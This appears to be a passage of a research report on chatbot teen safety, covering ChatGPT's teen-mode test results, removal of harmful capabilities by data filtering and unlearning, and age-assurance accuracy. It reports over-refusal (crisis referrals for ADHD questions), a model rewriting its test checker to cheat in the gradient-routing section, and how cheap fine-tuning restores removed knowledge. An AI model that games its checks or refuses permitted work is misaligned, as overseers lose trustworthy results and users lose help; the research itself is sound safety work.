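A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI had built the teen rules into Astra's main round of later training. But it ran these tests with its under-18 protections switched on, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the protections. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, November 17, 2026).

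### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media tested the whole product as a teenager would use it. It ran the first round of its more than 4,000 prompts between July 13 and August 17, 2026. It repeated the prompts between August 25 and September 28, on accounts it had confirmed were in the new teen mode.

The mental-health tests used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource. Testers posing as 13-year-olds with linked parent accounts recorded what ChatGPT offered.

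| Share of the 201 replies with… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered no resource in more than a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists wanted one. The share of cases where it did offer one had fallen by three points, but with 201 prompts that could easily be chance. The variety of resources fell more clearly, from an average of about 1.9 of the three kinds to 1.6 among replies that offered any. Replies had also become about half as long, so ChatGPT may simply have been dropping the second suggestion.

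The average hides large swings by topic:

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

A fall from 63% to 3% is too large to be random variation. A rule or a model seems to have changed, perhaps so that ChatGPT gave hotlines only in reply to messages that mention suicide outright. The psychiatrists had judged that these prompts needed a crisis resource, though some clinicians might defend leaving out a hotline when a teenager says she feels low. Even for prompts about suicide and self-harm, 12% of replies offered no resource of any kind in either round.

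The clinical reviewers considered much of the content of ChatGPT's replies sound, and in places better than before the launch. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie count or help her hide her body-checking from her mother, and it identified near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of danger.

But its replies now rarely contained questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 crisis prompts had at least one, usually to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards only 13% did. One prompt described a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. A counselor would immediately ask where she was. The replies had also become harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level, even though this version was made for teenagers.

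OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's underlying models on August 6, before the first round of tests had finished, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, during the second. Teen mode's prompts, classifiers and settings also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its raters agreed. That matters more for judging whether a prompt called for a hotline than for whether the reply named one, which anyone can check.

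OpenAI reported a self-harm score of 0.987, while Common Sense Media found that 12% of replies to suicide and self-harm prompts offered no resource. These results are compatible because OpenAI mainly counted replies that did something forbidden, while Common Sense Media counted replies that did too little. Common Sense Media's testers also found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Training seems to have made the model better at withholding harmful information than at recognizing when to refer someone for help.

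### Romance, violence and friendship

ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play in these tests. It had also done so before teen mode launched, so these refusals can't be attributed to teen mode. ChatGPT was less likely to refuse when the romance was only implied. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the user's partner.

Safeguards against violent role-play were less reliable. When testers proposed a scene where a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined in one sentence and began narrating the scene in the next. In another case, it promised to keep a carnival shooting non-graphic and then played a father protecting his daughter. The Spec forbids first-person violent role-play with minors, even when it is non-graphic.

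ChatGPT's friend-like talk hardly changed after the launch. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts about relationships and development on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies worked the same way as before, and some were almost identical word for word. ChatGPT named a favorite color and agreed to talk all night, though it noted that sleep is important. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

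ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described harassment at a party or an aggressive brother, but it rarely did so when the worrying relationship was with ChatGPT itself.

### The parental-alert test

Parental alerts matter most when the model's own reply falls short. OpenAI offers them to parents who have linked their account to their child's. To find out what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teen accounts with linked parents. On each, a tester played one of four teenagers in crisis, such as a 14-year-old who has an abusive father and asks for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

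The longer mental-health tests produced four alerts. Before the launch, an account that had sent 990 prompts over several weeks triggered two, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts and triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on how much troubling history an account has built up than on how serious any one message is.

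OpenAI's other explanation was that alerts work only after a parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. It added this to its help pages after seeing a draft of the findings. Only some of the test accounts had been linked for less than that, so the delay probably doesn't explain every missing alert. But the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so it's hard to tell whether the history or the time since linking mattered. To separate the two, testers could link new accounts and wait a day before starting the crisis conversation.

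Under either explanation, a parent who links accounts after a frightening evening may get no alert that night. Some mental-health apps for teenagers did better in Common Sense Media's tests, where a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

### Other developers' models

Mpathic, a company that tests AI systems with clinicians, compared several developers' models. For its suicide test, Axios reported, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations of 10 to 15 turns each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness combined, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases.

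All of them did worse on eating disorders, missing subtle clues when users presented their behavior as dieting, discipline or fitness. This comparison tested them at only one point in time, so it can't show how much any developer's fix achieved. But it agrees with OpenAI's own scores, which were lowest for eating disorders, and with tests by Common Sense Media, which never got ChatGPT to provide an eating-disorder hotline. The likely reason is that the danger of a request can depend on who makes it. A 1,400-calorie meal plan is harmless for most people but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just left residential treatment, and training on obviously bad messages doesn't teach a model to tell such users apart very well.

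### Over-refusal

A model could get a perfect score on OpenAI's under-18 tests by refusing every request. A developer that trains a model hard to avoid harmful replies risks making it refuse too often, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people. OpenAI tries to avoid this with what it calls safe completion, in which the model declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest.

Changing a model's behavior to reduce harm doesn't have to make it less useful. OpenAI measures both how safely a model handles harmful requests and how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and found that GPT-6 Astra did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also found it less likely to refuse harmless requests or lecture users with needless caveats. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. These results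 are for users in general, and none of OpenAI's six under-18 categories measures how often the model refuses harmless questions from teenagers.

In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT's advice to teenagers on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was generally appropriate for their age. But ChatGPT also showed a milder form of excessive caution. It supplied a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists had decided that none of them needed one. A teenager who keeps getting crisis referrals for problems like lost homework may have stopped reading them by the time she needs one.

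### Which harms respond to training?

Changing a model's behavior works best against harms that a reviewer can recognize in a single reply. ChatGPT now reliably refuses explicit sexual role-play with teenagers and rarely explains how to self-harm. For these harms, a developer that keeps teenagers on its service can reasonably argue that training and filters protect them.

Training can also improve how models respond to users in crisis, but less dependably. OpenAI's clinicians found roughly 40–50% fewer undesired replies after the October 2025 update. Yet later models did worse on self-harm, and hotline referrals for depression almost stopped within weeks. Developers who rely on this kind of fix need to repeat the tests with every new model and publish the results by topic, because the average can stay nearly level while one group of users loses crisis support.

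Emotional dependence has responded least to changes in the model's behavior, partly because people disagree about what a good reply looks like. OpenAI's emotional-reliance taxonomy targets exclusive attachment that crowds out a user's relationships or obligations. Common Sense Media objects to much milder language, including "I'm glad you told me". In October 2025, OpenAI published a model answer for a user who prefers AI to people. It encourages the user to spend time with others but also includes "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" and "I can be here anytime". A model that learned from such examples would fail Common Sense Media's test even though it passed OpenAI's.

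The stricter rules for teenagers may also have been too new to have much effect. OpenAI's models can lag behind its Spec by months, and Common Sense Media finished testing less than six weeks after the launch. That explanation is now becoming less plausible. If the rules work, GPT-6.2 should give noticeably less friendly replies to the same 168 prompts.

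## Can a harmful capability be taken out of the model?

Fixing a model's behavior usually leaves it able to write the harmful reply. If removing the capability made that reply impossible, the developer wouldn't need to know who was asking or worry that a clever user might persuade the model to ignore its training.

### Declining and being unable

Suppose two chatbots both fail to explain how to make a nerve agent. The first learned the chemistry and then learned to refuse, while the second never came across the chemistry. Anyone who gets past the refusal will get an answer from the first, but probably nonsense from the second. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI about its own experiments, similarly argues that a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never refuses.

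*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) gives evidence that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to decline. In several language models, fine-tuning mainly changed how they responded to politically sensitive subjects and left their knowledge in place.

Researchers can test whether knowledge is missing from a model or only suppressed by fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject and measuring how much text it needs to catch up with an ordinary model. A model that had the knowledge all along needs only a little text to recover it, less than a model that has to learn it for the first time.

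### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone build a biological weapon. They used a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, and measured the model's knowledge of the stand-in with a public set of exam questions.

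The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. Software then flagged every document in the training collection that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version ran a classifier over the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

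The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology exam that scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

Next, the team tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either. But *circuit breaking*, an alternative safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

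However, the filtered models could still understand the facts they lacked, and they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A chatbot with web search could therefore look up much of what its developer had filtered out. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the passages.

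These models were weak by commercial standards, and an exam on facts is weak evidence of whether someone could make a weapon. The resistance also looks less impressive given how little money it might take to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the exam questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

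### Unlearning, and how knowledge returns

Few developers want to repeat months of training because they missed something. Unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer collects a *forget set* of material to erase and a *retain set* of material to keep, then adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the one without getting worse at the other. In a common version, training minimizes

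*L(θ) = −ℓ(θ; forget set) + λ ℓ(θ; retain set)*

where *ℓ* is the model's average prediction error and *λ* sets how strongly to protect the knowledge worth keeping. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets credit for being wrong about the forget set. Another method, known as RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of forbidden text toward random values.

Ideally, unlearning would produce a model that behaved as if it had never seen the forget set. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how close six methods came, using a model with 6 billion weights. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set. One method that also protected the retain set lowered this score to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set raised the score back to about 77%.

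Repeated or more aggressive unlearning sometimes prevented recovery, but usually by ruining the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues found one case where the removal seemed both permanent and confined to its target. In most of the other cases, the capability was only suppressed, and a brief relearning session could restore it.

A product can also regain removed knowledge without anyone attacking the model. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that testing the model alone can't show that knowledge has been removed from a system that also has external memory and search tools and receives later updates.

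### Stronger removal in 2026

Research since *Deep Ignorance* has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe stand-in for harmful knowledge, while preserving biology. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model (1.8 billion weights) at predicting medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents raised that fraction to only about one-thirtieth. Knowledge of biology suffered slightly, but other subjects showed no noticeable loss.

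The filtered models sometimes still wrote about medicine, and one claimed that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". In a public product, a confident false answer can be as dangerous as an accurate one, so developers still need to train filtered models to refuse. The models whose training data was filtered word by word learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined the two approaches. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text a model with about 1 billion weights needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

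| Method | Medical text needed to recover | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

A twentyfold gain is large, and it grew with the size of the model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of what a model this size is trained on. The absolute amounts also vary greatly between studies, probably because the ability to predict medical prose is much easier to recover than the facts needed for an exam, so only the ratios within one study are very informative.

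Filters also delete some useful material if they are strict and miss some harmful material if they are lenient. To deal with this, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained the model on everything but confined what it learned from labeled biology articles to a reserved set of weights, which they then deleted. Unlabeled biology articles tended to update the same weights, so the deletion also removed some of what the model had learned from them. Recovering the deleted knowledge took seven times as much text as it did after RMU, and roughly as much as after strict filtering.

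Maiwald and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against treating removal as permanent. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. The filter reduced knowledge of viral proteins more in larger models, without harming performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored that knowledge even in the largest model, using about $80 of computing.

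### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI tried removal on a popular product well before most of this research. In November 2022, it released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version was much worse at producing sexual images because the company had removed them from the training data. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornography.

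He reasoned that a model that can draw both children and naked adults may be able to combine them. Removing either subject should make that harder, and pornography was the easier one to give up.

Many users were furious. "They have nerfed the model," one wrote in a comment collected by Creative Bloq, and another complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Others thought users should have the choice. Mostaque replied in part that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, according to The Decoder. The removal therefore changed how the released model behaved, but its developer expected that users could reverse the change.

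### Which harms are separable?

A capability is *separable* if a developer can remove it without losing what people use the product for. To remove knowledge of nerve agents, a developer would delete a fairly short list of training documents, and a homework helper would work almost as well without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

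There is no such list for flattery. A chatbot that helps with a wedding toast has to be able to praise someone, and a good tutor tells a student which paragraph works. The sycophantic GPT-4o used the same skill to praise plans that deserved criticism. Emotional dependence draws on even more of what makes a chatbot pleasant: warmth, fluent conversation and attention to what the user said earlier. Removing these would protect the lonely teenager from attachment mainly by driving her away from the product.

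An experiment with children's stories suggests that removing only romance would be difficult too. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model whose developer could switch off particular story topics. With the deadline topic switched off, the model still predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. A model trained on text about friendship, jealousy and longing could likewise play a passable boyfriend with romance removed.

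Removal could make crisis conversations worse, because a chatbot has to understand a suicidal message to respond to it. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, a model trained without material on suicide might recognize the subject but confuse a plea for help with a question about *Romeo and Juliet*. Specific methods of self-harm are a better target for removal, although many are common knowledge and others can be worked out from ordinary facts about medicines.

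O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which don't require precise facts. They cite earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to understand abuse to avoid it.

Some bad behaviors may be separable even when the skills behind them aren't. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number puzzles that it could cheat at by rewriting the test that checked its answer. They added two sets of neurons to the model, one of which was meant to be deleted later. Whenever a monitor detected cheating, training updated only that set. With both sets active, up to 38% of the model's attempts used the cheat that the monitor could detect. Deleting the disposable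 set reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero, and the model kept its improvement at solving the puzzles.

A developer might try this on flattery, using a monitor that detects some flattering replies. That would be a behavior fix, since the model would still be able to flatter. Dependence would be harder to treat this way, because any single conversation may contain nothing for a monitor to flag.

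### Abusive image editing

Software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude has to find the person, keep the face recognizable, replace the clothes and paint a plausible body. Ordinary editing needs almost all of these abilities, for example to let someone try on a coat virtually or to restore a damaged family photograph. The exception is the knowledge of what a naked body looks like, which ordinary editing can easily do without.

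Removing that knowledge helps less than one might expect. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained versions of the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, including violence and weapons as well as nudity. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe images.

| Training images | Generated images judged unsafe |
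|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe, as collected | 20.6% |
| All images flagged by one classifier removed | 16.6% |
| All images flagged by any of four classifiers removed | 13.6% |
| One-classifier filter, plus a safer component for reading prompts | 9.6% |
| One-classifier filter, then fine-tuned on safe images | 25.3% |

Filtering didn't measurably reduce image quality, so there is little reason not to do it. The share of unsafe training images affected nudity and sexual content most, so the overall rates probably understate how much filtering helps against fake nudes. But even with the strictest filter, the model still produced unsafe images at a substantial rate. Friedrich and colleagues think the model assembles these images from safe parts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether dangerous abilities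 can emerge from approved data, and for images they apparently can.

These experiments used only text prompts, so they didn't test a further weakness of image editors. The user supplies the victim's likeness by uploading a photograph, much as the open-book exam supplied the missing biology, and filtering the training data can't remove a face that comes with the request. An abusive picture also doesn't have to be nude. Some of the images that X restricted in January 2026 showed real people in bikinis, which a model can learn to draw from any clothing catalog. Such pictures are abusive because the person didn't consent, and that usually isn't visible in the photograph.

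The case for removal is strongest for sexual images of children, because no legitimate product needs to make them. But researchers can't lawfully train or test a model on such images to measure how well removal works, and Friedrich and colleagues did neither. A developer can still remove nudity from a model that draws children, as Stability AI did. It would also need to check uploads, requests and finished pictures, because some of the ability would probably remain.

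### When the developer can't take the model back

A company that runs its own model can quickly add a classifier or close an account. Once it publishes the weights, people can run their own copies without its classifiers, age checks or monitoring, and the company can't recall those copies. Cheap fine-tuning can also undo refusal training. Any remaining protection has to come from what the model never learned, so the developer has to decide what to leave out of training before release.

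Some developers filter harmful material out of their training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content from that model's training data and describes plans for filters more tailored to individual harms. These efforts are hard for outsiders to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they removed. Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, told Fortune that the big labs are "incredibly secretive" about it.

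Even a good filter protects less against nudity in images than against weapons knowledge, because nude pictures are easy to find online, while the expert text needed to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is scarce. In *No Safe Dose*, even fine-tuning an image generator on a small collection of attractive, entirely safe photographs raised its unsafe rate by almost nine percentage points.

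A company that keeps a model on its own servers can remove a capability for only some users. Roland and colleagues put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language into separate modules of one model, so that a developer could switch each on or off depending on the user. A vaccine researcher could then use knowledge that the public can't reach, without the developer having to train two models. But removing a capability this way would be a form of access restriction, so the developer would again have to know who was asking.

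## How accurately can a service tell minors from adults?

A service that applies a rule only to minors can make two kinds of mistake. It can treat someone under 18 as an adult (a *missed minor*), so the rule doesn't protect them. It can also treat an adult as a minor (a *flagged adult*), so the adult loses features until they prove their age. Services can check age in several ways, which differ in how often they make each mistake and how much information about the user they require.

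### Four ways to establish age

*Self-declaration* means asking users for their age or date of birth and accepting the answer. It collects very little data and classifies honest teenagers correctly, but a child can get an adult account by claiming to be older. ChatGPT asked Common Sense Media's testers for an age at sign-up but never asked for proof.

*Age estimation* infers a person's age from a physical trait, usually the face. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age. The service compares the estimate with its age threshold and can then delete the picture. This works for teenagers who have no ID, but it fails when people look older or younger than they are. Glasses, a smile or poor lighting can also change the estimate.

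*Age inference* estimates age from account data and behavior, such as when someone is active and what they write about. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, point out that it can run continuously without interrupting anyone, and that an adult friend can't defeat it by helping with a single check. But it needs account history, so it is weakest on new accounts, and it probably can't tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. They found no clear data on how well it works.

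*Age verification* relies on a document or trusted record. The user photographs an ID and often takes a selfie to show that it's theirs, or a bank or government agency confirms their age from its records. Lueks and colleagues rate the reliability of verification as high and that of face estimation as low to medium. Verification mainly fails by excluding people who lack documents, including some adults and many young teenagers. German law, for example, doesn't require people under 16 to have an ID.

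People often call all four methods "age verification". *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru et al., 2026) reviewed 85 publications and found that researchers use the term for everything from document checks to self-reported ages. A company's claim that it verifies age therefore means little unless you know what evidence it accepts.

### Why fewer missed minors means more flagged adults

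Suppose an age-inference model estimates the probability that each account's owner is under 18, and the service treats the user as a minor if that probability is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also flags more adults. A 17-year-old who asks for help with chemistry every afternoon may look just like a 19-year-old student who does the same. If the model gives both accounts a probability of 40%, any threshold up to 40% flags the adult, and any higher threshold misses the minor. Avoiding both mistakes requires information that distinguishes the two users.

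The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a minor costs *C<sub>M</sub>* and flagging an adult costs *C<sub>A</sub>*, the service minimizes the expected cost by treating a user as a minor when

*p > C<sub>A</sub> / (C<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>)*

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as flagging an adult, the service should put an account in teen mode whenever its owner is more than 10% likely to be a minor. That includes an account whose owner is 85% likely to be an adult.

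The harm from misclassifying a user depends on what the company does to users it identifies as minors. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in teen mode can still use most of the product, but one whom Character.AI wrongly identifies as a teenager loses open-ended chat, which is probably why they came. A company that restricts access therefore has more reason than one that only changes its model's answers to set a high threshold for classifying someone as a minor, even though a higher threshold misses more minors.

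### Face checks and the age buffer

Services that use face checks usually manage this trade-off with a *buffer*, requiring an estimated age well above the legal one. For instance, a user might have to look 25 to pass a check for 18. People who look younger can still get in by proving their age another way, usually with an ID.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known test of software that estimates age from photographs of faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results on photographs from immigration offices and other collections. By its August 2025 update, it covered 33 programs. When the software had to estimate a person's age as at least 25 for them to pass, the share of 17-year-olds who wrongly passed ranged from 1.9% with the best program to 52.2% with the worst. For 14-year-olds, it ranged from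 0.1% to 24.6%.

The results for programs from two companies, Regula and Yoti, show that more adults fail the age check when the buffer is larger. The last column gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

| Program | Estimated age required | 17-year-olds who pass | 18-year-olds who need other proof | All adults who need other proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 25 | 2.4% | 96% | 13% |
| Regula | 28 | 0.5% | 99% | 19% |
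| Yoti (newest version tested) | 25 | 6.7% | 91% | 9% |
| Yoti (newest version tested) | 28 | 1.9% | 98% | 15% |

A face check with a buffer is a mild inconvenience for most adults, but it is nearly the same as an ID check for 18-year-olds, because more than nine in ten of them fail it. The method's main advantage is that it needs no documents, but only people who look older than the required age benefit.

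The immigration photographs were also better than many selfies. The programs generally did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, and the tests did not cover disguises or users who try again after failing. But the software is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, the lowest rate of wrongly passing minors with a buffer of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

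### Australia's trial at 13 and 16

Many online services set their limits at 13 or 16 rather than 18, and a buffer is much harder to use at those ages. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* reports that Australia tested more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, and calls age assurance practical and achievable. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which covers face checks, includes results by true age, mostly from tests in schools.

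| True age | Passed a check for 13 and over | Passed a check for 16 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all children under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed as 16 or over. If the software had guessed too high as often as too low, fewer than half should have passed, so it probably tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. The figures for 16 and over leave out two vendors whose software consistently did badly, so they overstate how well a product chosen at random from the market would perform.

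The Age Check Certification Scheme describes its results more favorably than its data justify. It reports a gray zone of two or three years on either side of the age limit and says that errors outside it are negligible. For example, it says that a check for 13 reliably rejects 11- and 12-year-olds, but in its table 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds pass. At the 16 limit, the software wrongly rejects 8.5% of 16-year-olds according to the text, but 13.9% according to the table. The table is probably the better guide because it gives sample sizes for each age.

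The Scheme recommends buffers because it doesn't expect face estimation to enforce an exact age limit. But a buffer only works if the people who fail it have another way to prove their age. A 30-year-old who looks 24 can show a driver's license, but a 16-year-old who looks 15 often has no proof of age, so a strict check would keep out many of the teenagers the rule is meant to let in.

### Errors by sex and skin tone

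When NIST tested 33 programs with a required age of 25, 30 of them wrongly passed a larger share of girls than boys aged 14 to 17. Yoti's newest program passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. The 15-year-old girl with an AI boyfriend would therefore be more likely to get through many face checks than a boy her age.

Hanaoka and colleagues compared people by region of birth, as a rough stand-in for ethnicity, and did not measure skin tone. Among 17-year-old girls, Regula's program wrongly passed about 7% of those born in East Africa and 2% of those born in Eastern Europe. Cognitec's passed 8% and 0.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of up to three percentage points, but similarly large gaps appeared with many programs.

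In the Australian trial, the average error in estimating age was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for those with medium skin tones and 3.01 for those with the darkest. The Scheme judged these differences acceptable under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for employment discrimination. It interpreted the rule to mean that no group's error should differ from the average by much more than 20%.

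An average error of three years may put a 15-year-old on the wrong side of an age limit, even if it makes no difference for a 40-year-old. The average also doesn't show whether the software tends to guess too old or too young. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis that found the software was less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds. Young people from these groups were therefore more likely to be wrongly judged over the age limit, and older people to be wrongly judged under it. The Scheme acknowledged that it had tested too few people in some groups, including First Nations people, to settle the question.

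### Guessing age from a voice

Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing, so a service might try to estimate their age from their voice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose audio models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia could tell if a speaker was over 13, using recordings of 278 American children who were all under 13. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the recordings. Every model that gave usable answers also classified some of the children as over 18.

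A child is much more likely to pass an age check if they can retry it. When the researchers played recordings of children to Google's Gemini with various background noises, 6.1% of its answers wrongly placed the child over 13. But they asked about each child 27 times, and Gemini placed 68% of the children over 13 at least once. A service that lets users retry a failed check could let most children through, even with a low error rate per attempt.

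The error rate also depends on what a service does when the model refuses to answer. On six-second clips, 42.5% of the OpenAI model's answers were wrong. Counting its refusals as "child" lowers the error rate to 14.7%, while counting them as "adult" raises it to 80.1%.

The researchers also found a fault that an ordinary monitoring system would have missed. A software library had garbled the recordings, so Gemini received an unreadable string of text instead of audio. It still gave an age for most of the clips. Its guesses averaged 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4, and it described them as having mature adult voices. A developer who tested only the model, and not the software that delivers the audio, would not have found the fault.

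Models built specifically to judge age from speech can do considerably better than these. The study included no adults, so it can't show how many the models would flag. It does suggest that a short text sample is an even worse guide to age than a voice. When Stewart and colleagues gave the Google and OpenAI models transcripts of the same speech, both judged the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13 more than half the time.

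### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT mainly relies on self-declaration and inference. When users say they are adults, a model looks for signs that the stated age is false. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the stated age among the model's signals. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, adds the general topics users discuss.

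The prediction can change, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may move to the teen version. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and keeps access to the account in the meantime. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure.

Adults can leave the teen version by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI promised in January 2026 that wrongly placed users would always have a fast and simple way to restore full access. But according to its help page, only adults moved out of the adult version by an updated age prediction can verify at any time. Others have to check whether their account has the option.

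OpenAI gives no error rate for its system in either document. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal's coverage of OpenAI's plans for an adult mode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026), the Journal found that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

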